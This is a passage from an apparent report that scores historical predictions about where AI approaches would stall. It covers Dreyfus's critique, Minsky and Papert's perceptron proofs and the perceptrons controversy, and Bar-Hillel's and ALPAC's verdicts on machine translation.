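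The line between the two formal areas is the weakest part of the scheme. Dreyfus put draughts on the easy side because, he wrote, a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert gave seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in draughts and thirty in chess. At seven moves a turn, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 7²⁰, or about 80,000 trillion, sequences, which would take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Samuel's program could not search that many. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth in both games, and faster in chess. This puts chess further out of reach for a given computer, but a faster computer brings it closer.

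Dreyfus set no scores or dates, so anyone judging his forecast has to choose a standard. For chess and theorem proving, we can use Simon's predictions that a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess standard can also apply to Go. For translation and image recognition, the performance of a competent adult seems reasonable. The table below scores the forecast first as a claim about programs that use hand-written rules and search, then as a claim about any program on a digital computer.

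| Area and task | Score for hand-written rules and search | Score for any program on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Right: such programs handle rote tasks easily | Right |
| Simple formal | Right: the program Chinook won a world title at draughts in 1994 | Right |
| Complex formal: chess | Wrong: Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Wrong, for the same reason |
| Complex formal: Go | Right: without neural networks, programs reached only strong amateur level | Wrong: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
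| Complex formal: theorem proving | Divided: a search program settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, but few such successes followed | Wrong: language models settled famous open problems in 2026 |
| Non-formal: translation | Right: hand-written rules never coped with the ambiguity of open text | Wrong: large language models translate fluently on almost any subject |
| Non-formal: image recognition | Right: hand-written descriptions failed on varied photographs | Wrong: deep networks cut the lowest error rate on ImageNet to 15 percent in 2012 and under 3 percent by 2017 |

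Dreyfus forecast no stall in two of the areas, so we learn little about him as a critic from his successes there. On the broad reading, his forecasts for the other two areas were wrong. On the narrow reading, he was entirely right about the non-formal area and partly right about the complex formal area.

Some of these scores are firmer than others. The translation score depends on how good a translation has to be. ImageNet tests the sorting of photographs, which is only part of what people do when they recognise things. The Robbins conjecture, the algebra problem solved in 1996, had been open since the 1930s, but mathematicians might dispute whether it was important enough for Simon's prediction. The conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points is clearly important enough. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, as The Decoder reported that month.

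Chess counts against Dreyfus on either reading. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had mostly written. It relied on counting out on an enormous scale, without anything like a player's sense of where to look. Dreyfus had asked whether the speed of computers could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant methods, and in chess it could.

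Dreyfus wrote that for a finite game like chess the objection was only practical, and that only experiment could show how far faster machines would get. But he also suggested that the boundary was near, and he argued that attempts to refine the definition of "danger" would run into a limit in principle. Deep Blue managed with fairly crude definitions because it looked so far ahead.

In 1968 Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do, and that Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran an early chess program in 1957. Simon's chess forecast was no better than Dreyfus's, since the computer champion Simon predicted arrived thirty years after his deadline.

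Go supports Dreyfus's diagnosis better. His table lists "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the proper procedure for chess and Go. AlphaGo comes close to this description. Its networks proposed moves and judged positions without looking ahead, and its search examined the consequences. Dreyfus correctly identified what Go programs built on rules and search were missing, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could not supply it.

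### What Dreyfus meant by a digital computer

The scoring doesn't settle which of the two forecasts Dreyfus made. Muehlhauser, who found the paper largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight", argues that Dreyfus predicted only that one approach would stall. He concedes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but says other passages make clear that Dreyfus meant one programmed with the techniques of symbolic AI. He adds that others used the term just as loosely, citing Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that then existed.

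In their textbook, Russell and Norvig similarly read Dreyfus's critique as directed at one way of programming computers, with logical rules and without learning. They joke that a book with a title that specific might have had less impact.

In *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of part of their paper on famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues read the 1965 text more broadly. They admire it as the work of an outsider who was often right for the right reasons. But they say the text "strongly suggests that AI progress was bounded", and that Dreyfus failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods. They give no weight to his later statement that he had never claimed AI's goals were impossible.

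The passages that best support the narrow reading concern learning and simulation. Dreyfus wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate ordinary language was "to program it to learn about the world", which seems to leave open the possibility that learning machines could succeed. He also accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle solve the equations that describe it. But nobody knew those equations, and he thought solving even the simplest of them would take a prohibitive amount of time.

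Two pages after the remark about learning, however, Dreyfus added that an appeal to learning could not bypass the problem, because learning a language already takes the three human abilities. His review of pattern recognition included a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own features, and he judged that it too lacked human flexibility. He wrote that machines that could handle the non-formal area "could not be digital computers", and that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition". He advised researchers to think, in the long run, of "non-digital automata".

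Dreyfus did not drop the claim at once. Papert quotes a 1967 article in which Dreyfus argued that "a certain kind of computer: the digital computer" could not produce intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus said he was not arguing against all computers, since the brain is a computer that does produce it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he wrote that attempts to program digital computers "to exhibit fully formed adult intelligence must fail" in the non-formal area. The words "fully formed" may leave room for a machine that starts out ignorant and learns, but they are weak grounds for reinterpreting the earlier paper.

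These passages support Armstrong and colleagues. Dreyfus's 1965 forecast covers digital computers in general, and the way it offers past their limits is a different kind of hardware. A neural network that succeeded on ordinary digital chips would therefore refute the forecast, and such networks have now succeeded at several of the tasks Dreyfus placed out of reach. By the escape test, the forecast is far from limited to one approach to AI.

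Dreyfus's reasons are narrower than his conclusion, which is why careful readers come away thinking he objected only to rule-following programs. The horse race, the regress and the sorted operations all show problems for programs that represent a situation as a list of explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus extended his argument to digital computers in general by assuming that a machine made of discrete parts can represent the world only in discrete and explicit pieces. Papert called this a pun. The symbol x is definite as a mark in a program, but it can stand for a number that nobody has determined. Similarly, every weight in a neural network is an exact number in a digital memory, but no single weight has to stand for a fact about faces or horses.

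Dreyfus had come close to making this point himself. When he discussed simulating the brain, he said that a digital computer solving the equations of a non-digital device would not process the same information as the device. The computer would handle numbers about the device's physical state, while the device dealt with the problem in its own way. That is a fair description of a computer running a neural network. He dismissed such a simulation as impractical because he thought it required the equations of a real brain. Rosenblatt's perceptron, which was simple enough to simulate and learned its weights through training, does not appear in his bibliography.

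### What he wrote about neural networks in 1992

By the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus had changed the scope of his forecast. He described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt" to justify an intuition that symbolic AI, which he now called by John Haugeland's name, "Good Old-Fashioned AI", would fail. He granted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He kept the same target in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998).

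He also credited Rosenblatt with proposing to build a learning device "or simulate such a device on a digital computer". He now said that a computer running such a simulation did not count as a system that manipulates symbols by rules. If the 1965 paper had included this exception, his forecasts about Go, translation and image recognition would all have stood, and only chess would have counted clearly against him.

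In the new edition, Dreyfus wrote that the dream of building intelligence from symbolic representations of everyday facts was highly likely to be over by the end of the century. Douglas Lenat was then leading a ten-year project called Cyc, whose staff were writing down millions of facts that everybody takes for granted, such as that George Bush wears underwear. Lenat gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus gave both an approach and a date in this forecast, which he never did together in the 1965 paper. By 2000 statistical learning had taken the lead in language and speech, and Cyc could not read and learn from ordinary books as Lenat had hoped. Dreyfus was right about the approach, although work on Cyc continued.

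Dreyfus welcomed neural networks because they answered a question that had troubled him for years. Defenders of symbolic AI had long asked what intelligence could be other than symbol manipulation, and his own suggestion, that the brain stores something like holograms of past situations, had convinced nobody. A network trained on pairs of situations and responses was a much better answer because it needed no theory of the subject and no list of relevant features.

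But Dreyfus did not forecast that networks would succeed. He wondered whether their designers, like the AI researchers of the 1960s, were basing their hopes on isolated successes that might not generalise. Researchers had assumed that the hidden units of a trained network would learn the relevant features of a task on their own, but he reported that this had proved "problematic". He now doubted a second approach for much the same reason as the first, because a network also has to identify what is relevant in a new situation.

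## Minsky and Papert on single-layer and multilayer networks

Dreyfus doubted neural networks in 1992 because of a few years of mixed results, whereas Minsky and Papert (1969), whom he had often attacked, had analyzed an early kind of network mathematically. In *Perceptrons*, they proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple-looking tasks. They also guessed that adding layers would be fruitless. The proofs still hold, but the guess was badly wrong. Since the guess concerned only one approach to AI, it counts against the view that critics of single methods are usually right.

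### What a single threshold unit cannot do

A threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. With both weights set to 1, it computes "or" if θ is 0.5 and "and" if θ is 1.5. No setting makes it compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The weights would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
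- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training cannot succeed because no weights satisfy all the conditions.

A network with two hidden units solves the problem. Unit A computes "or", switching on when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5. Unit B computes "and", switching on when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and switches on when A − B > 0.5.

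| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can write these weights down by hand, but in 1969 researchers lacked a good general method for a network with hidden units to learn its weights from examples.

### Order, parity and connectedness

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of a much more general theory. Minsky and Papert studied a perceptron that computes a set of yes-or-no features of an image, each of which may depend on several points, and then takes a weighted vote of those features. If the features are unrestricted, the machine can compute anything, because one of the features could be the right answer. They therefore asked how many points each feature must depend on. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defines the order of a property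 as the smallest k for which a weighted vote can decide the property using features that each depend on at most k points.

Exclusive-or has order 2. A feature that switches on when both inputs are on is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is above 0 only when exactly one input is on. Some properties that look hard also have low order. Convexity has order at most 3, however large the image, because a figure is not convex if it contains two points but not the point halfway between them. A perceptron can check every such set of three points and reject the figure if any set fails.

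Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest possible order. It is n for an image of n points, so at least one feature has to depend on the whole image. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so the proof can average the weighted total over every rearrangement of the points. If each feature depends on at most k points, the result is a polynomial in the number of black points with a degree no higher than k. With three points, the total has to be low for 0 black points, high for 1, low for 2 and high for 3. A curve that rises, falls and rises again needs a degree of at least three, and each extra point in the image adds another turn. The weights also grow so large that storing them would take more information than storing the complete list of images with an odd number of black points.

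Connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece, has no fixed order either. Minsky and Papert found that to test for it on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a perceptron needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

They gave a simpler proof that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each of its features covers only a small region. The proof uses a long, disconnected figure whose ends are too far apart for any feature to cover both. Changing either end alone connects the figure, but changing both leaves it disconnected. To classify the original figure and the two connected versions correctly, the perceptron must have a total that rises above the threshold when either end alone is changed. When both ends are changed, the total rises by the sum of those two increases, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The argument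 is the same as in the exclusive-or proof, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

An ordinary step-by-step program can easily determine whether a figure is connected by tracing its boundaries. The 1967 paper gives a method that needs slightly more than 2 log₂ n squares of memory tape for an image of n points, or about 27 squares for 10,000 points. The theorem therefore limits only one way of computing.

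*Perceptrons* also questioned the significance of the best-known result in the perceptron's favour, a theorem that training will eventually find correct weights if any exist. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a real machine has a finite number of possible settings, so trying them all would also find the right one. What matters is how long training takes, and they showed that for some geometric tasks the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the image.

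### The judgment that more layers would be "sterile"

Minsky and Papert knew that none of these theorems rules out networks with several layers. Their 1967 paper briefly discusses machines proposed by A. Gamba, in which one layer of threshold units feeds another, and states that such machines can compute parity. One way to compute it is to extend the exclusive-or network above. For n inputs, the network has n hidden units. The first switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on up to n. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If five inputs are on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if six are on, it is 0. Minsky and Papert thought that connectedness would still need an exponential number of units in such a machine.

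Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert briefly discussed deeper networks, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. If the units in every layer are restricted in order and the network has no loops, they wrote, it can compute only properties of finite order. If the only restriction is the absence of loops, the theory becomes too general to be useful. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues, such as its simplicity and its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. But they called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and suggested that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, a proof that training would find good weights.

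O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, since Minsky and Papert called their statement an intuition and asked others to test it. But it is still a forecast, and a reader choosing a research topic in 1969 would naturally have taken it as advice to choose something else. It concerns only multilayer networks without loops, so a symbolic program's success would not refute it, and it passes the escape test as a paradigm-bound forecast. It has no date, and "sterile" is a vague standard.

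### Back-propagation and the 1988 epilogue

In 1986, back-propagation gave researchers a practical way to train hidden units. In one demonstration that year, a network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps. Each step presented one of the four input pairs, so the network saw each pair 558 times on average. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, asked whether people should be more impressed that the network had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

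Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with a new epilogue on the revival of neural networks. In his essay, Papert summarised its main warning, that the new theories might rest on "quicksand" because all the demonstrations used toy-sized problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up on realistic ones. He believed that networks, like programs that search by brute force, "scale very badly". The epilogue also conjectured that learning parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, would become increasingly intractable as the number of inputs grew. Parity has no correlation with any function of fewer inputs. Knowing 99 of 100 random bits gives no information about the parity of all 100, so a network that has found part of the answer gets no sign that it is on the right track.

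The general warning failed as a forecast, though it was sensible in 1988, when the evidence consisted mostly of small examples. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, more than 100,000 times as many as Rosenblatt's Mark I. Problems tend to become much harder as the number of variables grows, which is known as the "curse of dimensionality". Church (2022) suggests in *Emerging trends* that deep networks not only escape this curse but "thrive on scale". He calls this a conjecture and says industrial practice is well ahead of theory, but the practice is enough to refute the claim that networks scale very badly on speech, images and text.

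The conjecture about parity has held up much better. In the version that theorists study now, the learner is given strings of bits, and the correct answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares the task to a treasure hunt with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder". The box gives a true reading with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a random one otherwise. A network with the right weights could do the task, but training by small improvements fails because there is almost no usable signal about which changes are improvements.

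No one discovered the convergence theorem that the 1969 passage had suggested might rescue multilayer networks. Back-propagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Complexity theorists have proved that training some networks of just two units is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, whereas a single unit can be trained in polynomial time. Minsky and Papert were right that the mathematical guarantees would not carry over, but wrong to expect that a method without them would be useless, because most of the tasks people care about are much easier to learn than parity.

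In *The problem with perceptrons*, from an interview recorded in January 2011, Minsky still said that a network which only passes signals from layer to layer cannot learn to count the objects in a picture. He called the belief that a different training method had overcome this a "false rumor". He had a point about networks of fixed size. The parity network described above needs a hidden unit for every input, so it cannot handle a larger image without more units, whereas a program with a loop can count for as long as necessary. But his own 1967 paper shows that, for an image of any given size, a large enough network does not have this limit. The practical question by 2011 was whether networks without loops could do useful work, and they had been reading bank cheques for years.

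### Scoring three versions of the claim

People have used *Perceptrons* to support three claims that differ greatly in scope. The table shows how an observer might have scored each claim in 1985, just before the revival, and how it scores in 2026.

| Claim | Basis in 1969 | Score in 1985 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer networks with features of limited order cannot compute parity or connectedness on large images | Proof | Right | Right |
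| Multilayer networks trained by the methods of 1969 will not get far | Experiments and intuition | Right, as far as anyone had tested it | Probably right |
| Neural networks in general will not get far | None beyond the two lines above | Apparently right | Wrong |

Minsky and Papert's claim about single-layer networks is a theorem rather than a forecast, so it could be wrong only if the proof contained a mistake. The forecast was the assumption that the tasks these networks could not do were typical of the tasks that mattered. Even for single layers, they were not entirely typical. Minsky and Papert themselves said that adjusting weights could be practical and valuable when the features suited the task, as in Samuel's draughts program.

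Minsky and Papert based their claim about 1969 methods on experience. They estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and related machines, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger seldom helped much. This looks like a stall in the strict sense, although the book's introduction gives no scores. This report rates the claim only "probably right" as of 2026 because few people had any reason to keep testing the older methods once back-propagation existed.

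AlexNet was enough to refute the broadest claim, and large language models removed any remaining doubt. Minsky and Papert came close to making this claim in their "sterile" sentence, which covers many-layered networks without loops and is not limited to the training methods of the day. They allowed for an exception if a convergence theorem were found, but these networks succeeded without one. On a fair reading, they wrongly forecast, with hedges, that most of the neural network approach would stall.

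A defender of Minsky and Papert could say that a multilayer network with back-propagation is a different approach from the one they had in mind. Whether it is depends on how much a method can change before it counts as new. But *Perceptrons* explicitly discusses multilayer networks, so a defender cannot say that they had never considered them.

### How a theorem became a verdict on the whole approach

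By the 1970s many people in AI believed that Minsky and Papert had proved much more than they had. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how this happened in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Once a controversy is settled, he argues, the losing side finds it harder every year to make its case sound plausible, because the winners' view shapes textbooks, habits and career paths.

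Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), is about what he calls the official history. According to this history, the proofs showed that further progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which was then becoming an established field with its own leaders and funding system. Opinions about what the proofs meant varied considerably among people who worked on networks.

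Olazaran's thesis also follows a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and so cannot explain why it closed. That goes too far here, because the four inequalities would prevent a single unit from computing exclusive-or no matter who controlled the grants. His account is much more convincing on how the limits of single-layer networks came to be generalized to all networks, a step that no theorem supported.

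Papert's essay partly confirms the standard story, which he retold as a version of Snow White. He and Minsky are the huntsman whom a jealous sister, symbolic AI, sends to kill neural networks, but the heart they bring back is a pig's. Their book had exposed serious limits in one-layer networks, but Papert conceded that it "was misleading" when it implied that such networks were central to connectionism, another name for the neural network approach. He admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to a feeling that networks were wasting money and effort, but he denied that he and Minsky had aimed to kill the approach. More than half the book, he wrote, was about surprising things that perceptrons can do, and he blamed a culture in AI of seeking a single verdict on every mechanism.

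The dates make it hard to blame the decline of neural networks on the book alone. Rosenblatt (1962) was already complaining of a controversy that had lasted since 1957. He blamed it partly on the lack of rigour in his own early reports and partly on newspapers with headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Many of the leading groups had moved on before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which built a network called Madaline, never found a good way to train all its layers and turned to adaptive filters for signals in the mid-1960s. Nilsson published a textbook on learning machines in 1965 and went on to work on Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic logic. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, he says that networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train multilayer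 ones. Minsky and Papert themselves maintained in 1988 that progress had practically stopped before they published.

These recollections come from people with a stake in the story, two of whom were accused of causing the decline. The publication date is also slightly misleading, because the central theorems were in print by 1967 and specialists could have heard the arguments earlier. Even so, there is good evidence that the work was in difficulty before 1969, notably the disappointing results that *Perceptrons* itself reports. The book probably did more to keep people away afterwards than to drive them out.

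### Whether a revived approach had really stalled

Neural networks made little visible progress for about fifteen years, returned in the late 1980s, lost ground again to other kinds of statistical learning, and have dominated AI since about 2012. In *Perceptrons Revisited*, Bottou (2015) calls the repeated collapses of machine learning and its predecessors "extinction cycles", though neural networks recovered both times.

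Whether a forecast of a stall was right in such a case depends on its time horizon. It would have been close to correct to predict that multilayer networks would produce nothing important before 1980, but wrong to predict that they never would. Avoiding them would have been good advice for a funding agency that wanted working machines within ten years, and terrible advice for Hinton, who began his doctoral work in 1972 and has spent most of his career on neural networks. The word "sterile" has no date attached, but people do not normally call a line of research sterile if they expect it to flourish in forty years, so the natural reading is open-ended. On that reading the forecast failed, even though it would have looked correct at almost any time in its first fifteen years.

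The forecast may also have helped cause the lack of progress between 1969 and 1985. When respected critics say that an approach will stall, students choose other subjects and agencies fund other work. Few new results appear, and people take this as a sign that the critics were right. But few results would also appear if the approach really were hopeless, so the lack of progress alone cannot show which explanation is correct. The critics needed to show that networks would stall even if capable people kept working on them, and for most of that period not many did.

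A handful of people produced important ideas during the supposed stall. Yuxi Liu, in *The Backstory of Backpropagation* (2023), says Paul Werbos has the best claim to have invented backpropagation, which he set out in a 1974 doctoral thesis. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published a multilayer network for recognising patterns in 1980, with a layout that later image networks adopted. Papert said, as a criticism, that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, a shortage of ideas, or of people looking for them, delayed the demonstrations, and more researchers might have found those ideas sooner.

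Liu lists several reasons besides Minsky and Papert's book why people resisted back-propagation for twenty years: they assumed that neurons only switch on or off, they wanted networks to carry out logical operations, they feared that training would get stuck at a mediocre setting, and they were unlucky. Network researchers held some of these assumptions themselves, and would have held them without the book. In his summary of *The Perceptron Controversy*, Liu attributes the decline in the 1960s to technical limits on scaling.

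The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* claim that the gap between what the two men proved and what people believed they had proved set the field back by more than a decade. That seems too confident. If more people had been working on neural networks, back-propagation might well have become widely known in the mid-1970s instead of 1986. But AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics chips, and nobody in 1980 had such a collection of photographs or chips nearly as powerful. Steady funding could have brought the small demonstrations forward by perhaps ten years and cheque reading by somewhat less, but it could hardly have brought deep learning's dominance forward by nearly as much.

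The years of neglect are therefore weak evidence for the forecast. The earlier experiments by a hundred groups are stronger evidence, because those people were trying to make networks work. Anyone who counts another forecast as correct because researchers abandoned the approach needs to check how many people were still working on it, and with how much money, when progress stopped. Recent forecasts about deep learning at least avoid this problem, because they have not discouraged researchers so far.

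## Forecasts about hand-written grammars and expert systems

Few people were still working on neural networks in the years when their lack of progress seemed to prove the critics right, but machine translation had many researchers when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time at the end of 1958, up from about three in 1952, when he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. He argued that many of the newcomers were pursuing an impossible goal.

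Most of these groups relied on hand-written grammars and dictionaries. Twenty years later, expert systems relied on hand-written rules in much the same way. Critics were largely right about where both approaches would stall. But critics also dismissed the statistical methods that later replaced hand-written grammars, and Bar-Hillel came to doubt that machines could learn to translate.

### The box in the pen

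Bar-Hillel argued that "fully automatic high quality translation" was not feasible. By this he meant translation by a computer, without a human editor, that was as good as the work of an average qualified translator. This standard allowed for some mistakes, since qualified translators make them too. He made his case in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

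"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Every reader knows at once that "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that the meaning of any word becomes clear if one looks at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge to interpret those words.

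He showed the difficulty with another pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", which contain the same words. A program that matched "pen" with related words nearby would choose the writing tool both times and be wrong the second time.

Readers work out which kind of pen is meant from knowledge that isn't about English. They know that a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, adds that readers must reason that a thing is normally smaller than whatever it is in.

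Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would. Dreyfus, who also thought digital computers could not translate ordinary language, used a similar argument five years later.

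Bar-Hillel also warned against measuring progress by the number of possibilities a program rules out. He gave the figures in an earlier version of the paper, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959). If each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English translations, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. Only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain. The program has ruled out more than 99.99 percent of the combinations, but a fifth of the words are still unsettled. Bar-Hillel expected those words to take many times the effort of the rest, and a few percent to remain unsettled however much effort was made.

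His demonstration does not show that a program would fall short of his own standard, the average translator. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought occasional cases were enough, because a translation service would then always need an editor. But a program that misread one "pen" in a thousand pages could still translate as well as the average translator. The example shows that translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, but not that a machine could never have enough of it.

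### Whether Bar-Hillel meant grammars or machines

Bar-Hillel wrote about full automation for about ten years, and the scope of his forecast grew.

| Year | What he ruled out | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Accurate, fully automatic translation in the near future | Success with trillions of bits of storage, with programs that learn, or with both |
| 1959 | Any "imaginable" program that could settle the meaning of "pen" | Research on machines that learn to translate, which he listed among the problems with "a real challenge in them" |
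| 1960 | Fully automatic, high-quality translation "altogether" | Possibly machines that learn, since he wrote that no other kind would ever translate well consistently |
| 1962 | Translation by fixed rules and translation by learning | Learning on principles that nobody yet knew |

The exception that Bar-Hillel (1953) allowed in *Machine Translation* proved very accurate. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, learned all of its 175 billion weights, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. In another early essay, which Nirenburg (1995) quotes, Bar-Hillel wrote that the machines of the day would come to a full stop wherever translation required them to understand the text, but that this might soon change.

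In a series of lectures, the last titled "Why machines won't learn to translate well", Bar-Hillel (1962) withdrew the exception for learning. He had been reading about artificial intelligence and was appalled by talk he called careless and irresponsible. Samuel's draughts program improved with practice, but Samuel had given it the complete rules and a good set of strategies, and training only changed the strategies' order of importance. Perceptrons had learned to recognise patterns. Bar-Hillel thought it would be "disastrous to extrapolate" from either Samuel's program or perceptrons to translation.

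He also noted that children master most of their language's grammar by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking at most a few hundred thousand utterances. He argued that they can do this because evolution has given the human brain a special faculty for language. He saw no point in trying to teach a computer grammar until engineers could start it off in a state like a newborn's.

Language models learned grammar by starting with random weights and training on trillions of words. A few hundred thousand utterances of ten words each come to a few million words, so a model gets roughly a million times as much language as the children Bar-Hillel described. He may have been right that a machine without an inborn faculty could not learn from what a child hears, but he did not consider what it might learn from vastly more language.

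By the escape test, the 1953 forecast covers only programs that follow fixed rules on small machines. The 1960 forecast is much wider, because success by any program on an electronic computer would refute it. Macklovitch considers a narrower reading, in which Bar-Hillel showed only that the research groups of his time could not reach their goal, but he thinks Bar-Hillel meant the broad one. He cites a 1962 article in which Bar-Hillel wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

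Bar-Hillel did allow for "a radical change in the whole approach" in the same article, and his lectures discuss only learning machines built on known principles, which in 1962 did not include back-propagation. But he named perceptrons, the ancestors of the networks that now translate, and saw nothing in them that would help. His claim was about computers in general, while his best argument was about the difficulty of writing down what people know. Dreyfus's 1965 paper also draws a broad conclusion from narrower reasons.

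### What the ALPAC report predicted

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies supporting machine translation. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired it. One member, Anthony Oettinger (1963), had already written that he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's criticism.

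*Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) defined machine translation as a computer turning a text into a useful translation with no human translating or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. A Georgetown University project had tried to produce useful translations in 1962 after eight years of work, but people had to edit the results, and the whole process took slightly longer than ordinary human translation.

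ALPAC printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One system left the reader to choose between alternatives such as "state/condition/position". Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a test with Russian physics texts, readers of unedited machine translations were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

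The output had been more readable ten years earlier. In January 1954 Georgetown and IBM publicly demonstrated a system that had only 250 words and six grammar rules, according to *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004). Its designers could choose sentences that suited it, such as one about the price of crude oil. ALPAC called such results "deceptively encouraging". Programs had not necessarily got worse, since the later ones had to translate ordinary articles, but the comparison shows how little the early demonstration had revealed about the difficulty of the task.

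ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but wrote that nobody could rule it out. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the work on machine translation at MIT. Yngve agreed that it was then useless without editing, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. The committee thought it wise to continue the research as science and recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

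Hirst (2013) writes that the report drew furious criticism, partly for being too narrowly focused. Part of the report's case concerned the supply and price of human translation, not the abilities of computers. The committee found that the government had more translators than it needed and could buy good human translations for less than it paid for edited machine output.

ALPAC's forecast applied to all methods of machine translation, including hand-written grammars, but only for the near future. It came true, since unedited machine translation of general scientific text remained poor for decades. The later success of neural networks does not count against the forecast, because ALPAC did not predict that machines would never translate well.

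### From word counts to neural networks

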